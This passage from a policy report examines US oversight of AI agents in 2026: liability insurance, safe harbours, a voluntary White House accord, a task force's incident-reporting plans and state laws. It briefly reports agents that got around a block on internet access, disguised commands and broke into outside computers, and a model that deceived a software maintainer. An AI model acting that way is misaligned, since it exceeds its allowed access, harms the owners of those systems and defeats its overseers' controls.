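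**Compulsory insurance** would require developers to buy cover before running or selling powerful agents, which would protect victims when a developer cannot pay. A large lab could afford Pell's $40,000, but a start-up whose agent did the same to 10,000 companies would owe $400 million. Insurers could also charge developers less if they tested more safely, which would reward precautions before anything went wrong.

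But insurers have few past losses to price from. They also rely on accidents happening at different times, while one flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims in a day. In late 2025 several insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If insurers will not sell the cover, requiring it would in effect ban companies too small to set aside the money themselves. A government fund for the largest losses could solve that, but taxpayers might end up paying for the labs' mistakes.

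A **safe harbour** would protect a lab from some lawsuits if it followed an approved set of precautions. Since 2018, Ohio has offered businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a similar defence against some data-breach claims. Halden would know in advance what it had to do, such as limit the agent's internet access and monitor the agent in real time. That certainty could persuade a lab to adopt precautions sooner than the distant prospect of a negligence suit would.

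A lab might do only what the standard requires. AI agents improve quickly, and a checklist written before July 2026 might well have left out agents that pass messages to one another. If Halden followed an outdated list, Pell would have to cover its own losses. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if it protected labs only from punitive damages and still made them pay a victim's actual costs.

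## The voluntary accord, incident reporting and the case for new law

To prevent harm, the administration relies mainly on the accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to control their models, let outsiders check the controls and keep their boards informed. They did not promise to report incidents to the government, so the Force is designing a separate reporting system.

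### What the companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long, plus a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarised its clauses, and *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quoted much of the text.

| Clause | What the companies agreed to do | What it leaves open |
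|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | Which tests to run, and which results should stop work |
| Internal checks | Give a team the power to make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can halt a test or a release |
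| Outside assessment | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who counts as independent, what they may see and whether they may publish |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems | What happens if the committee does nothing |
| Industry meetings | Meet regularly to set standards and best practices | Any deadline for agreeing on them |
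| Future law | Accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law | Which steps, and when |

The promise about hacking is the most ambitious. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems, so at least half of the signatories knew how hard that promise would be to keep. The promise to monitor models is narrower, covering only "training and deployment", while most of the known break-ins happened during tests. A lab could treat testing as part of training, but the accord would be clearer if it mentioned tests.

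The accord also states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to Clayton's language about responsibility, but it is only a promise to be careful, and no clause mentions compensation if that care fails. The accord also doesn't mention protecting model weights or research from spies, so it has little to do with Clayton's warning about espionage.

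The accord's structure resembles financial oversight at a listed company, where managers run the financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits the accounts and a committee of directors oversees the process. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress strengthened this system in 2002 by requiring chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, making knowingly false certification a crime and creating a body to inspect the auditors. The accord has no equivalent of these three measures. AI auditors also have no standards as settled as accounting rules to check a company against.

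The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord in some form, or had promised them before, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. The average score was 53 per cent overall and 17 per cent for securing model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not check, and the new accord does not require companies to publish their audits.

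### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the keynote at its developer conference that day.

Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign. Both companies develop their own models and host other developers' models for their cloud customers. An agent running in their data centres could therefore do harm that neither company has made even a moral commitment to prevent.

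Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. It grew out of his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang, who helped win over other guests. Stan cited a *Politico* report that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

The industry wrote the accord, which probably explains how six competitors agreed so quickly and may also explain why it has no penalties or timetable. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a finished achievement and declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

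### What "morally binding" means in law

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution", but courts could not enforce it directly as they can a constitution. A contract generally requires each side to give something in exchange, the terms to be reasonably definite and both sides to intend to be legally bound. The clauses described in press reports contain no promise from the government, words such as "robust" are vague, and "morally" suggests that nobody intended a legal obligation. If a company never hired an outside auditor, neither the government nor the victim of a break-in could sue it for that alone.

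The accord could still serve as evidence in other cases. In a negligence suit, a victim could argue that a lab skipped a precaution its chief executive had endorsed. Courts often let juries consider a company's standards and the usual practice in its industry, though neither settles whether the company was careless. The FTC could treat a false claim of compliance as deceptive if the claim mattered to customers. These legal risks give companies some reason to comply with the accord.

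### The Force's programme

Trump said at the White House that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the accord. He announced the Force five days later. The Force's 120 days, which Gold counted from the charter's adoption, end on 12 February 2027.

The Force has split the work into several projects:

- **The accord.** Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, were to run a working group on it, Stan reported. Clayton took over Cairncross's job on an acting basis in November, so he may now be leading the group alone.
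- **Incident reports.** Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to build a system through which labs give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.
- **Enforcement.** A committee involving the Justice Department and the FTC is to deal with law enforcement and responsibility.
- **Risk.** The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology is to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses, and on "model control and accountability".

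The working group could do the most to make the accord meaningful. It could define who counts as an independent auditor, set a minimum level of access and ask each company to publish a summary of its results. Companies could still refuse, but the public could at least see which ones did.

The advisers' report will need careful reading because Zuckerberg and Huang may help write its section on accountability, and would then be assessing an accord they helped design. Trump appointed both men to the council in March 2026 and made Sacks a co-chair. All three know the industry well, but Zuckerberg and Huang run companies that signed the accord, and both promoted it.

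*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), published two days before the first official meeting, reports that Claude's visa applications prompted the Force's first "action". The resulting warning to AI companies against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" sets no deadline in days for notification.

The Force has published little since October. Press reports up to early December describe no finished reporting system, no standards from the working group and no report from the science advisers. Bodies with their own legal powers have taken the clearest steps. For example, the FTC has demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and California has sued OpenAI. The Force still has more than two months left, so it has not necessarily failed, but companies don't yet know exactly what it wants them to report.

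### Reporting duties in California and New York

No general federal law requires an AI lab to tell the government that its agent broke into someone else's computer. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares them with the system Michael is designing.

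| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | The Force's planned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | Largely the same kinds of incident | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues |
| Whom to tell | The state Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The federal government |
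| How soon | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or sooner if people are in imminent danger | "Early", with no period announced |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None without a legal basis |

Both laws can penalise only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That includes the best-known labs but not a small company that has trained a very capable model. A $1 million fine would mean little to a company such as OpenAI, which was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September. The publicity might matter more, because a state would have to accuse the company openly of hiding an incident.

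SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
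- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If a foreign service copied a lab's weights, the lab would not have to report the theft under the first category until someone was hurt. By then the thief might have been running the model for months. This is the largest gap in the law with respect to Clayton's warning about espionage, because intelligence agencies could do the most with a report in the first few days after a theft.

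The break-ins of July 2026 also fit the definition badly. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI might have had to report the attack on Hugging Face as deception, since its agents got around the block on internet access and disguised some of their commands. But OpenAI could reply that the test was designed to elicit hacking, and that the agents' behaviour did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In the British test, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer rather than its own developer. Claude's visa applications would almost certainly not count.

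The Force's list therefore suits what agents have done much better than California's law, which would have missed most of the known incidents. The Force plans to ask about most of them, but it cannot punish a lab for staying silent, whereas California's law has a deadline and a penalty. A federal law could combine the Force's broad list with the states' deadlines and fines.

SB 53 lets California accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that complied with the federal version would then also satisfy the state. Michael's system might qualify if it set firm deadlines and covered everything on California's list, but a vague request for early warnings would not.

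The administration would prefer that states not regulate AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites a December 2025 executive order meant to protect companies from inconsistent state laws. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 applies unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

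### What could go wrong with a reporting system

Too many reports could bury the important ones. People try to get around the safeguards of popular chatbots all the time, and most successful attempts produce nothing worse than rude text. A useful rule would require immediate notice of jailbreaks that unlock dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in a power company's network, and a monthly summary of minor ones. If an agent enters an outsider's computer, that should probably count as urgent, because the owner may not know about it.

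A lab may also fear that its report will become evidence against it. Ferguson helps lead the Force and runs the agency that is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Aviation has partly solved this problem. American pilots can report unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not police them. If they do so within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives its penalties, though not for crimes or accidents. Regulators learn about dangers they would otherwise miss, but some careless pilots go unpunished.

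The Force could similarly promise to treat prompt reporting as a reason for leniency. It should not promise immunity for the break-in, since a lab could then run a reckless test and escape punishment by reporting it promptly. The Force also could not take away a victim's right to sue.

Michael has publicly insulted Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, has disclosed several of the known incidents. Anthropic might reasonably worry about how he would use its reports. He also works for the Pentagon, which has its own uses for any new way to break into computers that the reports might reveal. Sending them to CISA, a civilian agency, would ease both concerns, though CISA has recently had staff cuts.

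Rugaber and colleagues reported that the United States and China agreed, during Xi's visit in September, to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Good incident reporting could help here too, because American officials cannot warn Beijing about a runaway agent if the lab that built it has not told them.

### The case against writing rules now

Scott Kupor, another of the Force's leaders, thinks detailed legislation would soon be out of date. In an interview for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), he warned against regulation that assumes "a static set of knowledge" and has unintended consequences. SB 53, which California's legislators passed in September 2025, is a decent example, because its definition of an incident barely covers the ways AI agents were breaking into companies ten months later.

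Kupor's argument is good against fixed technical requirements but much weaker against a duty to report. A law requiring labs to run a particular hacking test might be useless within a year, but a requirement to report any unauthorised entry into someone else's computer would still make sense if the agents and their methods changed completely. Congress can also set a general duty and let an agency update the details, as it does in many industries.

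Kupor and other officials also believe outside audits and reports to directors can discipline companies through securities law, almost as strongly as a regulator could. Suppose an auditor tells a lab's board that nobody is watching the lab's agents during tests, and the company then assures investors that its monitoring works. Investors who lose money when the truth comes out could sue for fraud, and the SEC could bring a case. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, shareholders can also sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, and a written audit report makes it harder for directors to claim they did not know.

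The theory has a gap because securities law protects investors rather than the people whose computers an agent enters. Companies generally have to be truthful about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. At that scale, a break-in that costs a small company $40,000 would hardly matter to investors unless it led to an investigation or frightened customers. OpenAI has delayed its own share offering, so for now the regular disclosure rules for listed companies do not apply to it, though the ban on fraud still does when it raises money privately.

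Events in late September gave both sides an example. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model. But *The New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns from inside the company, months before its agents first broke into other organisations' computers, as Basu noted. An independent board committee might have taken such warnings more seriously, or it might have agreed with the executives, and under the accord people outside the company would not necessarily find out.

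### The case for binding law

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. His argument rests on developers' incentives. A lab that delays a model to improve its safeguards bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to a faster competitor, while strangers suffer much of the harm if the safeguards fail. A voluntary promise doesn't change that incentive, and the most careful company loses the most by keeping it. A law that bound every large developer would reduce that disadvantage.

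Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, also doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing, and said the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more favourable, and thought the accord tried to balance regulation with room to innovate, including on better safety methods. That is a fair point about detailed rules, but reporting an incident to the government would not stop a lab from innovating.

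Congress also has options between self-policing and a licence for every model. It could require reports of serious incidents, protect employees who raise concerns and make outside audits compulsory, all without letting any official veto a release. A reporting duty looks the easiest of these to justify, because it places little burden on developers when nothing goes wrong and the reports would show legislators whether they need stricter rules.

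The Congress elected in November may try to pass a law. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027, about five weeks before the Force's deadline. Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. On the day of the accord, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for "guardrails". Less than three weeks later, Fox used the same word for what the White House was moving to establish.

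The administration and Democrats could still reach a bargain. The administration wants one national standard instead of many state laws, and only Congress can reliably provide that. Democrats could agree to this in return for binding duties on reporting and audits. States such as California would object if the national rules were weaker than their own. The accord helps supporters of a law because six companies have already agreed that writing its steps into law may make sense.

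### An industry body with rules of its own

Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. The article covers priorities for the task force set out by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen also covered the security of models whose weights anyone can download. An organisation of leading American labs could do little to control such models.

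Clayton knows this kind of regulation well from chairing the SEC, where he oversaw FINRA, the private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. FINRA's staff know the business, and its members fund the organisation. An AI equivalent could update a testing standard in weeks, which would answer Kupor's worry about rules going out of date.

FINRA works because it is backed by law. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, so a firm cannot escape a fine by resigning, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. An AI body without such a law would be much like the accord, even with its own staff and office. It could not make Microsoft or Amazon join, and it could not set rules stricter than its least willing important member would accept.

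Competition law would be another problem. If competing labs agreed to delay their models, customers might accuse them of colluding to limit supply, even if the labs had acted for safety reasons. Congress could exempt agreements that a public agency had approved. So an industry body strong enough to discipline a leading lab would probably need new legislation too, though much less than a full federal regulator would.

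### Divisions within the administration

Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win the AI race. Curi nevertheless found disagreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. By October the department had reviewed leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks and Michael were wary of slowing development or adding rules that would reduce competition among frontier companies.

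Their worry about competition is partly justified. A large lab can afford lawyers, auditors and a compliance department, while a start-up may not be able to, so rules that the largest companies support can also protect those companies from newcomers. California and New York avoid much of this problem by limiting the duties to companies above a certain revenue.

It is therefore striking that Michael is in charge of the reporting system. As a sceptic, he may design one that collects only what the government needs, and companies that dislike regulation may trust it more. He could also leave it so weak that labs ignore it. A published deadline and a list of incidents that labs must always report would be early signs that he intends the system to work.

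Clayton has to hold these camps together. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that the Force would assess the technology's risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Two weeks later he threatened companies with vigorous FTC enforcement. The two positions are compatible if he wants few new rules and strict enforcement of existing ones, but that approach works only where existing rules apply. Kupor said one possible outcome was to divide AI regulation among existing agencies. Each could then use its own expertise, though a general-purpose agent that books flights, trades shares and writes software would not fit neatly under any one of them.

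### An intelligence chief in charge of domestic policy

A DNI does not normally run domestic technology policy, but there are good arguments for making an exception. Clayton can see classified evidence of what foreign governments are doing with AI and to AI companies, which a commerce or science official might receive late or not at all. His main job is already to get 18 organisations to cooperate when he cannot command most of them, and the Force requires much the same skill. He also gained experience at the SEC with audits, disclosure and self-regulation, the tools the administration prefers.

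The objections concern Clayton's office more than Clayton himself. Intelligence officers are supposed to tell a president the truth, even when it is inconvenient for the president's policy, but Clayton now makes the policy as well. If the agencies concluded that American labs were losing the race with China, or that the accord was failing, their report would go to the White House through the man responsible for the accord. Clayton described the OpenAI bugging case as a foreign threat before prosecutors had charged anyone with spying, which shows how a policy message can go beyond the evidence.

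American law and custom also keep foreign intelligence apart from domestic affairs. The 1947 law that created the CIA denied it police powers and any internal security role. Congress tightened its oversight after investigators in the 1970s revealed that intelligence agencies had spied on American activists. The Associated Press reported that the Force will deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Some may not want to tell the head of American intelligence about their concerns, even if he does not intend to collect information on them.

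AI companies hold an unusual amount of private material, since people ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers. Clayton's chairmanship gives him no right to see any of it. But regular contact between the labs and the intelligence chief could make customers suspect that he can, especially abroad, where American models compete with Chinese ones. A clear written rule would help by barring the Force from receiving customers' conversations and requiring incident reports to leave out personal details wherever possible.

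The agencies he coordinates also have conflicting interests in software flaws. The National Security Agency protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so a newly discovered flaw can be valuable to it while it remains unfixed. A lab that reports how its agent got into a server would want the software's maker to fix the flaw quickly. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for its own use, but companies may want a firmer promise before they share everything.

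The final issue is Clayton's workload, as he now holds three demanding posts. A single official can settle disputes faster than a committee of equals, but a major attack on American networks could take up all his time just when the Force's report is due.

On 19 October Gold reported that Clayton had received "mostly positive marks so far in Washington", and quoted an assessment of him as "hyper-competent and a problem-solver with good instincts". The report came four days after the Force's first official meeting, so people could judge how he worked with colleagues but not whether AI companies had become safer. People who deal with a powerful official also have reasons to praise him to a reporter. The reporting system will be a better test, because outsiders will be able to compare what labs disclose with what their victims discover.
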